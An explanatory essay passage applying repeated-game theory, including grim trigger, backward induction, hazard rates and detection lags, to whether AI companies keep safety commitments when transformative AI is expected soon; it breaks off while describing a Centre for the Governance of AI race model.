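# Known and uncertain endpoints: how short AI timelines change the incentive for restraint

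## Repeated dealings, restraint and the two ways they can end

The leader of an AI company can sometimes gain by breaking a commitment. Suppose the company has promised to finish safety tests before it releases a new model, and skipping them would put it two months ahead of its closest rival. In a more extreme case, the leader controls an AI system powerful enough to help a small group seize control of a country. Conscience stops some people from doing such things. Others hold back partly because they expect consequences: rivals would drop their own safety promises, staff would leave or talk to the press, investors would pull out, the company would face lawsuits, and governments would step in.

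Restraint here means forgoing a gain available now because others would respond later. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world so much that the present balance of power and means of punishment may not survive it. If the leader and those who could punish the leader all expect such AI soon, they expect less time in which a threat of punishment could be carried out. How much restraint survives depends a good deal on whether everyone knows when the last dealings will take place, or knows only that any of them might be the last.

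Game theorists study this problem with repeated games. The same players face the same choice, called the stage game, in every round, and each can respond to what the others did in earlier rounds.

### The stage game

The usual stage game is the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, two AI companies can each keep or break their safety commitments. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and the second is company B's.

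| | B keeps its commitment | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its commitment** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation payoff (T), the 3 is the reward for mutual restraint (R), the 1 is the punishment payoff when both break their commitments (P), and the 0 is the sucker's payoff (S). The exact numbers are a convention. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the condition for a prisoner's dilemma as T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

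If the companies play once, both break their commitments. A gets more by breaking whether B keeps its commitment (5 rather than 3) or breaks it (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for B. Each ends up with 1, though both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a common view that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality, which can arise even if the players aren't selfish. Leaders of AI companies, for example, may sincerely believe that the world is safer if their own company develops advanced AI first. Two such leaders can each do worse, by their own standards, than if both had held back.

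### What later rounds add

Suppose the companies play repeatedly, with no last round, and each follows grim trigger, which means it cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A payoff in the next round is worth only a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same payoff today. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next round and 0.81 if it comes the round after.

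A company that always keeps its commitment, against a rival that does the same, gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

(Let z stand for 1 + δ + δ² + …. Multiplying z by δ removes only the first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ).)

A company that breaks its commitment today gets 5 today. From the next round on, its rival breaks too, and the best it can then do is to go on breaking, for 1 a round:

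5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ

and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Waiting a few rounds before breaking doesn't change the answer, because with no last round every round looks like the first.

The same result follows without the algebra, because breaking the commitment gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the later rounds together weigh as much as the present one (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1), so the gain and the losses cancel. Game theorists call the weight of expected later dealings in today's choice the "shadow of the future".

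Under grim trigger, the rival would carry out the punishment. After a breach each company expects the other to defect, and a company that went back to cooperating on its own would get 0 instead of 1. This result depends on how the strategy is worded. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, examines a "naive" version in which a player punishes only the other side's defections. That version fails because it requires the player who defected to cooperate in the round when the other starts punishing. In the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, the strategy covers this case by having the player who deviated first keep deviating.

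Milder punishments than defecting for ever can also sustain restraint, but only if the players are more patient. Slantchev looks at players who respond to a breach by defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then forgive. With his payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the one-time gain from a breach equals the cost of each round of punishment, as it also does with 5, 3, 1 and 0. One round of punishment is never enough. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and the threshold falls towards 0.5 as the punishment gets longer. So 0.5 is the most favourable threshold for restraint in this game, and it depends on having plenty of time to punish.

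The derivation also favours cooperation by assuming that each company sees a breach before the next round begins. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that the possibility of cooperation depends jointly on how much the players discount the future and how well they can monitor each other, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company has skipped a safety test. The derivation also assumes that each company is sure of the other's strategy. Suppose instead that A thinks its rival is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to always defect. On average, grim trigger then pays A at least as much as always defecting if 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ (with payoffs again multiplied by 1 − δ), which raises the threshold to 0.6. This threshold depends on the sucker's payoff, which was absent from the earlier condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette find in their survey of experiments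 that people cooperate at high rates only when cooperation is robust to this kind of uncertainty.

The threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), also depends heavily on the payoffs. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, used two games with the same temptation payoff (T = 48) and punishment payoff (P = 20), but different rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 40 and R = 24). The threshold is 0.29 in the first game and 0.86 in the second, so their discount factor of 0.75 could support steady mutual cooperation in the first but not the second. A larger temptation payoff also raises the threshold. If the temptation payoff in the table above rises from 5 to 101, while the reward stays at 3 and the punishment at 1, players need a discount factor of at least 0.98. If the prize for pulling ahead in AI is very large, restraint may be fragile even among patient people who expect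 to deal with each other for decades.

Grim trigger's success is one instance of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states several versions. Roughly, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. An outcome is sustained if no player gains by departing from the arrangement alone. In the game above, a hostile rival can force a company down to 1, so mutual restraint, which gives each company 3, qualifies. So do many lopsided arrangements. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

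The theorem shows what patience makes possible, but it is a weak guide to what people will do. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) proves that, under mild conditions, sufficiently patient players could do anything over a finite stretch of an endless game and still be in equilibrium. A few years of either good or bad behaviour among AI companies would therefore fit the theory.

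### A last round that everyone knows, and a hazard

All of these results depend on there being a next round. Sometimes the players know in advance which round is last, as when a contract expires on a fixed date. In that round they have no later rounds to fear, and by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, the problem can spread to earlier rounds. In other cases dealings might stop after any round, and nobody knows which. The hazard is the chance that dealings end in the coming period, given that they have not ended yet.

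Rasmusen compares a game that lasts exactly eight rounds with one that lasts eight rounds on average. A constant one-in-eight chance of ending after each round gives that average. The two games look similar at the start, but after seven rounds, players in the first have one round left, while players in the second, if it is still going, can expect eight more. Players in the second game never know that they are in the last round.

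A hazard of ending reduces the value of future payoffs in the same way as impatience, because a payoff in the next round arrives only if there is a next round. If δ stands for patience alone and h for the hazard, that payoff is worth δ(1 − h) of its face value today. This effective discount factor replaces δ in the grim-trigger condition. Rasmusen writes it as (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ), where ω is the probability of ending and ρ is the rate at which people discount for time.

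Experimenters rely on this equivalence because a laboratory game can't go on forever. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the game runs for at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, for an average of nine rounds. This gives a discount factor of 0.8 from the fifth round on. Fréchette and Yuksel point out that the equivalence is exact only in theory, since their subjects responded slightly differently to shrinking payoffs than to a game that might stop.

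A fixed end has no special effect if the players don't know about it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for exactly 15 rounds, and showed them the number of the current round but never the total. The first version of the paper judged the models' cooperation against the backward-induction solution. The second version corrected this, because players who don't know the horizon are playing a game with an unknown horizon, even if the code fixes the number of rounds.

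Beliefs about AI usually resemble the hazard more than the expiring contract. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date transformative AI arrives, and few people would put all the probability on one day. The hazard this distribution implies may rise from year to year, but the simple formula assumes it is constant.

### What counts as the end

Dealings end when nobody can reward or punish earlier conduct any longer. This can happen without a catastrophe, while the companies still exist and their leaders are alive. One company's AI might give it such an advantage that no rival, court or government could make it do anything. Or a government might take over every AI laboratory in the country. The former rivals could then no longer retaliate against each other, and officials might not care who had kept their promises.

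The argument assumes that transformative AI would bring about an end of this kind, which could be wrong. Courts might survive the transition and try people for what they did before it. Companies that had kept their word might find partners afterwards, while those that had broken it found none. The arrival of transformative AI would then be one more round, perhaps a very important one, and the case for restraint would be about as strong under short timelines as it was before.

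A player's own action can also end the game. A last decisive move is an action that the other players can no longer punish or reverse once someone has taken it. It differs from a textbook hazard, where the game stops by chance, whatever the players do. The player who makes the last decisive move chooses when to make it, and the same act secures the gain and prevents punishment. If that player can then expect to do at least as well in every later round as by holding back, no discount factor is high enough to deter them. Patience might even make the move more attractive, since a patient player gives more weight to the later rounds in which they enjoy the result.

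In a plain repeated game, players return to the same stage game every round, so progress does not accumulate. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to a race. Each round, unsafe play moves a player forward 1.5 steps and safe play 1 step. The prize in each round is 4, and the final prize is 100. Because progress accumulates, a breach in one round can leave its victim in a weaker position in every later round.

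### Restraint toward rivals and restraint toward society

The game with two companies is a reasonable model of restraint between rivals because there are few players, they watch each other closely, and each can respond to a breach in kind. For example, if one company cuts its safety testing, the other can cut its own.

A leader's restraint toward society works differently, because staff, investors, courts, governments and the public have no matching safety commitment that they could break in return. They punish by other means, which often require many people to act together, even though each might prefer to leave the burden to others. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of cooperation in large populations, including models of legal and coercive enforcement, and emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on how people interact, what information they have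 and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Staff at AI companies have shown that they can at least speak together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on "pacing the frontier" from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Signing a statement is much less than going on strike, but it makes it easier for the signatories to find each other.

Courts also deter differently from grim trigger, which works through modest losses in a long series of later rounds. A court can impose one large loss, such as a prison sentence. The prospect can deter a leader who fears it even without an endless series of rounds, as long as there is a good enough chance that the court can still enforce its judgment when the case comes up. Restraint toward society therefore depends less on how many rounds the companies have left with each other than on how long public institutions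 keep their power over the leader.

Those two periods can differ in length. If one company buys the other, their rivalry ends, but the law still binds the buyer. Restraint toward a rival also isn't always good for everyone else. Economists use the same reasoning about repeated games to explain how competing firms keep prices high without signing an agreement, and two AI companies could similarly sustain a tacit understanding to keep quiet about each other's accidents.

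## The view that a known end removes restraint from the start

In the textbook result for a game with a known last round, restraint disappears from that round, then from the one before it, and so on back to the first, so two rational companies never hold back. If this result applied to AI, a firm date for transformative AI, known to everyone, would remove the companies' strategic reason for restraint today, even if the date were decades away.

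### Three rounds, solved from the end

Suppose the companies play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 exactly three times, and both know it. They count later payoffs in full, without discounting, which is the assumption most favorable to restraint.

Round 3 is the single game again, so both companies break their commitments and get 1 each, whatever has happened before.

In round 2 both companies can work this out. Each will get 1 in round 3 whatever it does now, so the payoffs they face are the usual ones plus 1:

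| | B keeps its commitment | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its commitment** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A breaks it** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adding the same amount to every cell doesn't change which choice is better, so both companies break again. In round 1 they can foresee two rounds of mutual defection, which adds 2 to every cell, and both still break. Each company gets 3 in total, though each could have had 9.

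Grim trigger can't sustain restraint here. If B follows it, A can keep its commitment for two rounds and break it in the third, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 instead of 9. If B expects this, B does better to break in round 2 (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) than in round 3 (3 + 3 + 1 = 7). A then does best to break in round 1, for 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, instead of waiting until round 2, for 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

The same reasoning holds whether the game lasts thirty rounds or three hundred. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, applies it to states and concludes that if they know when their dealings will end, the certainty of later conflict prevents cooperation now.

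### What the induction depends on

The argument applies only if the players share a last date, or at least a last possible date. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, told their subjects that a game would last between 7 and 17 rounds. Players who reached round 17 would know it was the last, so both should defect there, and therefore in round 16, and so on back to round 1. "No later than 2035" would thus remove restraint as fully as "in 2035", provided everyone was certain of it and knew that the others were too. That condition is demanding, because most people's timelines leave some chance of a later date, and the game theorist Abraham Neyman proved that even small departures from common knowledge of a game's length can restore cooperation.

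The argument also requires the stage game to have only one equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma does, so the companies in round 2 know what will happen in round 3. If the last round had both a good and a bad equilibrium, players could choose between them based on how everyone had behaved earlier.

Finally, the players must be rational and know about each other's rationality. Bruttel and colleagues point out that how much they must know grows with the length of the game. In the last round, each player only has to pursue their own payoff. One round earlier, each must also know that the other will do so, and one round before that, each must know that the other knows this. A three-round game requires two such levels of knowledge, and a seventeen-round game requires sixteen. Common knowledge of rationality covers every level. Hardly anyone reasons sixteen levels deep about a rival, but two levels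 are not absurd. Short timelines therefore make the induction more believable as a description of real people, because leaders who expect only two or three more major releases before the end need to think only two or three steps ahead.

*A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) lists another assumption, that players ignore the past and look only at future payoffs. This is harder to accept, because if two companies have kept their commitments for ten rounds even though the induction implied they should break them, each has some evidence that the other doesn't reason that way.

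### The chain-store game

In 1978, the German economist Reinhard Selten devised a game in which the induction is valid but few people would follow it. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, the store can either tolerate it, in which case both get 2, or start a price war, in which case both get 0.

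In the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will tolerate an entrant, and the twentieth competitor enters. A price war in town 19 therefore can't deter the twentieth competitor, so the store tolerates the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the store makes 40 in total.

Most people in the store's place would try to look tough. Suppose the store fights the first three entrants, the next 14 competitors stay out, and the store gives in to the last three. It earns 70 from the 14 that stay out and 6 from the last three, for a total of 76. Selten wrote that he would follow this policy himself. In the passage that Kaneko and Ishikawa quote, he adds that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

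They may have a good reason. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should treat such a game as a decision problem, by assigning a probability to each later choice by the others and working backward. A price war costs the store 2 today, and each competitor it scares off is worth an extra 3 (5 instead of 2). So fighting is profitable if the store expects it to scare off more than two-thirds of a competitor on average, which is likely enough when 19 are still to come. Fighting can't be profitable in the last town, and in the second-last it is profitable only if it is quite likely to scare off the final competitor.

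A government deciding whether to prosecute the first AI company that breaks a safety law is in a similar position. The case uses up money and goodwill now, and much of the benefit comes from companies behaving better afterwards. If officials expected to lose their power over AI companies after this case, deterrence would give them little reason to bring it.

Kaneko and Ishikawa trace people's refusal to follow the induction to the distance between the present choice and the imagined last move. Their example is a centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the payoffs gradually rise. If the game has 100 moves, the first player should, by the induction, stop at once for a payoff of 2, though both players could get about 200 by continuing to the end. In their theory, players who can't finely compare distant payoffs continue until close to the end, while those who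 can stop immediately. In a game of two or three rounds, the last move is close to the first, so Selten's colleagues might have been less willing to defy the induction.

### The argument that AI supplies a last round

In the AI version of this view, the last round comes just before one company or country gains a decisive advantage. Whoever breaks their commitments in that round might win more than in all the earlier rounds together, and nobody could punish them afterwards. If everyone can see that round coming, nobody will believe promises about it. Keeping a promise in the second-to-last round then won't lead others to show restraint in the last, which removes the incentive to keep it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

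Few writers argue in full that a known end removes restraint from the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) come close in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. They state that two countries playing a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times will race in every round. But they then drop that model, arguing that AGI could arrive at random in any round and would end the game.

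Other writers base their argument on the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence looks "extremely unstable", because a country that broke out of it could gain a decisive advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that disputes this framing of the race, quotes the passage. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails in a winner-takes-all race because states regard losing their sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that repeated play itself sharpens the incentive to compete, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

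The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts AGI with overfishing. A fleet that overfishes meets the same rivals year after year, and its catch shrinks as the fish run out. With AGI, the post argues, the prize doesn't shrink, and on the most pessimistic models there is effectively only one round, because whoever builds AGI first locks in their lead. The post also says this argument may fail, because a company that races could lose control of what it builds and never collect the prize.

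All of these are arguments that restraint will fail at the decisive moment. Even if they are right, companies might not break their promises years earlier. Backward induction is supposed to show that they would.

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies two players who share a resource that either can liquidate at any time. Liquidating ends the game, so it can't be punished. In a simple version, a round of mutual restraint gives each player 1, a player who liquidates alone gets 5, and two who liquidate together get 2 each. If both are sure to liquidate next round, waiting is worth at most 1 + 2 = 3, less than the 5 from liquidating alone now, so each liquidates now. Seven proves that restraint can unravel like this even in a game with no last round. The proof requires that the total of all remaining ordinary benefits eventually becomes tiny compared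 with the prize from liquidating, and that the prize grows too slowly to make up for discounting.

This fits the worry about AI better than a contract with an expiry date does, but the unraveling has a limit. Suppose the prize triples by the next round, so that two players who grab together then get 6 each. Waiting is now worth 1 + 6 = 7 without discounting, and a player should hold back this round even if they are certain that both will grab in the next. Similarly, a company whose AI will be much more useful for seizing power next year than it is now has a selfish reason to wait. The model also lets a player make the decisive grab in any round, whereas today's AI companies can't put themselves beyond punishment by skipping a safety test.

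Nobody can predict the date of the last round before a decisive advantage. Companies might recognise that round only when they reach it. Backward induction would then remove restraint only from that round and any earlier rounds in which they had warning of it. Before any warning, each company knows only that the decisive round might come next, so it weighs restraint as it would in a game with some chance of ending after each round.

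### If the last round can go well or badly

The size of the final prize makes no difference to the basic induction, so a gain of 2 in the last round removes restraint as completely as a gain of 98. But the size matters a great deal to the best-known ways of avoiding the induction's conclusion.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games with a known end. Under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, its average payoffs can come close to any that patient players could sustain in an endless game. The main condition is that each player does better in one equilibrium of the stage game (the single round that is repeated) than in another.

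The ordinary prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, but a third option can change that. Suppose each company can also sabotage the other, for example by attacking its data centres:

| | B keeps | B breaks | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −1 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −1 |
| **A sabotages** | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual breach, at 1 each, is still an equilibrium. So is mutual sabotage, at −2 each, because a company under attack does even worse if it doesn't strike back. Now suppose the companies play twice and plan to keep their commitments in round 1, then break them in round 2 if both kept them, and otherwise sabotage each other. A company that keeps its commitments in round 1 gets 3 + 1 = 4, while one that breaks them gets 5 − 2 = 3. Both companies therefore have reason to keep their commitments in round 1, even though they know exactly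 when the game ends. In a longer game, the same kind of plan sustains restraint in every round but the last.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, conclude that a game's length matters less than whether it ends with a phase in which the players can threaten each other severely enough. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, gives a weaker condition. It can be enough for one player to prefer one equilibrium to another, if the players who are already under threat can help or hurt the next player, and so on until every player can be threatened.

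This reply is weaker when the prize for breaking a commitment is large. In the example, the threat of losing 3 in the final round outweighs a gain of 2. If the gain were 98, the companies would need 33 final rounds to build a large enough threat, and in all of those rounds they would otherwise settle for mutual breach. Leaders with short timelines don't have 33 rounds to spare. Even when the prize is small, the plan protects every round except the last, which in the AI version is the round that people worry about most.

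The companies might also fail to carry out the threat. After a breach in round 1, both would rather forgive it and take 1 each in round 2 than punish it and take −2. If they expect to do so, the threat won't deter a breach. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) examined which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate in this way. As the number of rounds grows, many efficient outcomes survive in some games, while in others the possible average payoffs shrink to a single point. The sabotage example belongs to the second group because both companies always prefer to forgive. A punishment is more credible if it leaves the wronged company better off than forgiving would.

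The decisive round in AI can have one equilibrium or two, depending on what the players stand to lose in it. In the single-round model of Abraham and colleagues, if the shared harm from a dangerous AGI outweighs the expected gain from racing ahead, there are two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. With two equilibria, fear that the last round would turn into a race could support restraint in earlier rounds.

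### If players don't take every gain

Another reply drops the assumption that players pursue even the smallest advantage. In the approximate equilibria Roy Radner introduced in 1980, no player can gain more than a small amount in average payoff by changing strategy. Suppose two companies follow grim trigger for 20 rounds. Either can gain at most 2 points by breaking its commitment in the last round, an average of 0.1 points a round over the whole game. Companies willing to forgo a gain that small can keep their commitments throughout.

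Benoît and Krishna report two criticisms. The first is that a gain that is small on average can be large in total if the game is long. The second is that a total that is small compared with the whole game can be large compared with what remains near the end. In the last round, the company is choosing only between 3 and 5. The reply is weakest for the prize that the AI argument supposes. If breaking in round 20 yields 101 instead of 5, the gain averages 4.9 a round, which is more than the 3 a round that the companies get from restraint and too large for anyone to overlook by accident.

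David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that doubt about whether the other player is a committed cooperator can also delay defection, because even a selfish player may then gain by continuing to act like one.

Seven also proposes a solution concept, simple Nash equilibrium, that allows full restraint in quite short games. Each player picks a single probability of following grim trigger and must use it in every round. A player who wants to be a little less reliable in the last round therefore has to be a little less reliable in all of them. With H rounds, full grim trigger by both players is an equilibrium exactly when

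(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this becomes 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, so three rounds are enough. A very slightly unreliable player is about equally likely to slip first in any of the three. The player gains 2 from the slip in any round, but loses 4 to later punishment after a slip in round 1, 2 after a slip in round 2, and nothing after a slip in round 3. The average loss is also 2, so the player gains nothing by being unreliable. With a temptation payoff of 101 in every round, the same formula gives a minimum of 99 rounds.

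The result depends on assuming that players can't cooperate until the last round and then defect, which is the one deviation that drives backward induction. That assumption could fit an organisation that runs on fixed procedures and can't easily make an exception, but it doesn't fit a leader who keeps every promise for years while waiting until breaking one can no longer be punished.

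## The view that an uncertain end weakens restraint only by degree

A leader who plans to keep every promise until the last round, and then break one, has to know which round is the last. If dealings might end after any round, backward induction has no known last round to start from. As the chance of an ending rises, future rounds count for less, but only gradually, and restraint remains worthwhile as long as the expected value of continued cooperation exceeds the gain from a breach.

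Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply similar reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They illustrate the companies' dilemma over safety spending with a one-shot game, then warn that one-shot games probably make the problem look harder than it is. Companies that will deal with each other again have a reason to cooperate early, both to earn trust and to avoid retaliation. Askell and her co-authors also doubt that the race has a finish line. AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would still tempt companies to hurry but would have no last round.

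In a footnote they add that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a one-shot game, but they don't say how rapid it would have to be. A model with a constant hazard gives a rough estimate.

### How high the hazard can go

In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger sustains restraint if the effective discount factor is at least 0.5. Suppose each round lasts a year, the companies value next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and both expect the game to have the same chance of ending every year.

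| Yearly hazard | Effective discount factor | Total from always keeping the commitment | Total from breaking it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| 30% | 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Cooperation fails once the hazard h exceeds about 47%, because 0.95(1 − h) then drops below 0.5. Just below that level, the companies can still sustain restraint even though they expect to play only about two rounds, counting the present one. If they knew they would play exactly two, backward induction would rule out restraint.

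So future payoffs count for gradually less as the hazard rises, but in any one game restraint breaks down at a definite cutoff that depends on the payoffs. The cutoff would be a hazard of about 10% in the less cooperative of Fréchette and Yuksel's two games, where the threshold was 0.86. If a company thinks its rival is as likely to always defect as to follow grim trigger, the threshold of 0.6 gives a cutoff of about 37%. With a temptation payoff of 101, players this impatient would defect even if the hazard were zero. As timelines shorten, companies should give in to the largest temptations first and continue to resist the small ones.

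Nobody knows the real payoffs, so 47% is not an estimate for the AI industry. Assuming a constant hazard also leaves out hazards that rise over time and hazards that companies cause by racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hazards caused by racing can favour restraint.

### How quickly others respond

With yearly rounds, a company that breaks its commitment profits for a whole year before its rival responds. Rivals in AI may react much faster, so the length of a round in this model should match the detection lag, the time between a breach and when others can see it and respond.

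Suppose the lag is one month. A yearly hazard of 50% is equivalent to a monthly hazard of about 5.6%, because 0.944 to the twelfth power is about 0.5. Patience of 0.95 a year is about 0.996 a month, so the effective discount factor is 0.996 × 0.944, or about 0.94, which is far above the threshold. Both companies still see an even chance that their dealings will end within a year, but a breach now brings one month of extra payoff instead of twelve.

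The longest detection lag that still allows restraint, in years, is the L that solves

(0.95(1 − h))^L = 0.5

where h is the yearly hazard.

| Yearly hazard | Longest detection lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 years |
| 30% | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 11 months |
| 90% | 3.5 months |

Even a company that sees a 90% chance of the end coming within a year has reason to hold back if its rival would respond within three months. Faster detection can therefore at least partly make up for shorter timelines. A company that lets outside inspectors watch its safety testing gives its rivals a reason to trust it, even if they all expect the end soon.

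Courts are much slower. Suppose a lawsuit takes four years to reach a judgment, and the court loses its power over the company if transformative AI arrives first. With a yearly hazard of 10%, the penalty keeps about 53% of its weight in today's decision (0.855⁴). With a hazard of 50% it keeps about 5%, so the penalty would have to be about twenty times the gain to deter the company. Askell and colleagues similarly worry that regulation and liability law could be too slow to keep up with technical progress. Short timelines may therefore weaken a leader's restraint toward society well before they weaken its restraint toward rivals.

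The monthly calculation assumes that the two companies can still hurt each other after a breach. If they can't, even a fast response doesn't help. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that a country a few months behind on AGI could be behind permanently. If he is right, a rival that notices a breach after three months might find that the other side has already made its last decisive move.

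### A prize that comes all at once

The calculation also assumes that the gain builds up gradually, so that a quick response prevents most of it. But some gains arrive all at once, and responding within a month doesn't reverse them. For example, a company might steal a rival's most valuable model, or sell access to a dangerous system in a single large contract.

To see whether a company would resist such a prize, suppose that keeping its word brings it a benefit of 1 a year, compared with what it would get after a breach. It discounts the future at a yearly rate r, and dealings end at a constant rate h. Let V be the total value of the benefits still to come. Over a very short time dt, the company collects dt, and the value of everything afterwards shrinks by the fraction (r + h)dt. Because the hazard is constant, the future looks the same at the end of that time as at the start, so

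V = dt + (1 − (r + h)dt)V

which gives

V = 1/(r + h).

With a constant rate, the expected wait until the end is 1/h years. With r at 5%, the benefits are worth 6.7 if the expected wait is ten years, 2.6 if it is three years and 0.95 if it is one year. A company offered a one-off prize worth three years of benefits would therefore turn it down in the first case only. It would be indifferent if the expected wait were about three and a half years. (An expected wait of one year doesn't mean that the end will certainly come within the year. It means a chance of about 63%.)

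Patience matters much less when the end seems close. With a ten-year wait, a leader who didn't discount the future would value the benefits at 10 instead of 6.7, but with a one-year wait, the values would be 1 and 0.95. Replacing an impatient chief executive with a patient one does little good if the new one also expects transformative AI next year.

By the same formula, short timelines can change only some decisions. Without any hazard, the benefits would be worth 1/0.05 = 20, so the company would take a prize worth 25 years of benefits even if nobody expected transformative AI. It would turn down a prize worth half a year of benefits even with an expected wait of one year. If the expected wait falls from ten years to one, the company changes its mind only about prizes worth between 0.95 and 6.7 years of benefits. Control of a country is probably worth more than 20 years of good relations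 to a leader who wants it and has no scruples, so losing future dealings would not deter that leader, however long the timeline.

Some prizes also lose value when the end is near. If a stolen trade secret brings extra profit every year until transformative AI makes it worthless, its value is also a yearly amount divided by r + h. Shorter timelines then shrink the gain and the punishment by the same proportion, so the decision stays the same.

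### If earlier conduct counts after the end

All these calculations assume that once the end comes, it makes no difference who showed restraint before it, but the formula does not require this assumption.

Let D be the advantage, at the moment the end comes, of having kept one's word, measured in years of ordinary benefits. It might come from surviving courts or from partners who remember who was reliable. D is negative if restraint leaves a company worse off, for example because a less scrupulous rival won the race. The company now expects to gain hD a year on top of the ordinary benefit of 1, so restraint is worth

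(1 + hD)/(r + h).

| Expected wait | D = 0 | D = 3 | D = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 years | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 3.8 | −0.95 |

If D is 3, a company turns down the prize worth three years of benefits, however short the wait. If the expected wait is one year, a D of about 2.2 is enough. Because D is an average over what might happen, a one-in-four chance of a penalty equal to nine years of benefits would be enough. If D is −2 and the expected wait is one year, restraint has negative value, and a company would break its promise even without a prize.

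The value of restraint approaches D as the expected wait shrinks towards zero, and 1/r, or 20, as the wait grows without limit. If D is greater than 20, short timelines make restraint more attractive because they bring the reward or punishment closer. D might be that large for a leader who expects to spend the rest of their life in prison if ordinary courts survive transformative AI. So the effect of short timelines on one-off temptations depends a good deal on whether people expect institutions to survive, which the date of arrival doesn't determine.

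### An AI race with no known finish

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticize many models of arms and technology races as "static models with finite, known endpoints". Such models can't show whether the threat of future retaliation would sustain an agreement. Ordinary repeated games can, but they leave out the knowledge that competitors build up over time.

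The draft's model has two states, one ahead of the other. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which produces a discovery with some probability. Each discovery that advances the frontier has a constant probability of being transformative AI, after which neither state can act. The winner benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

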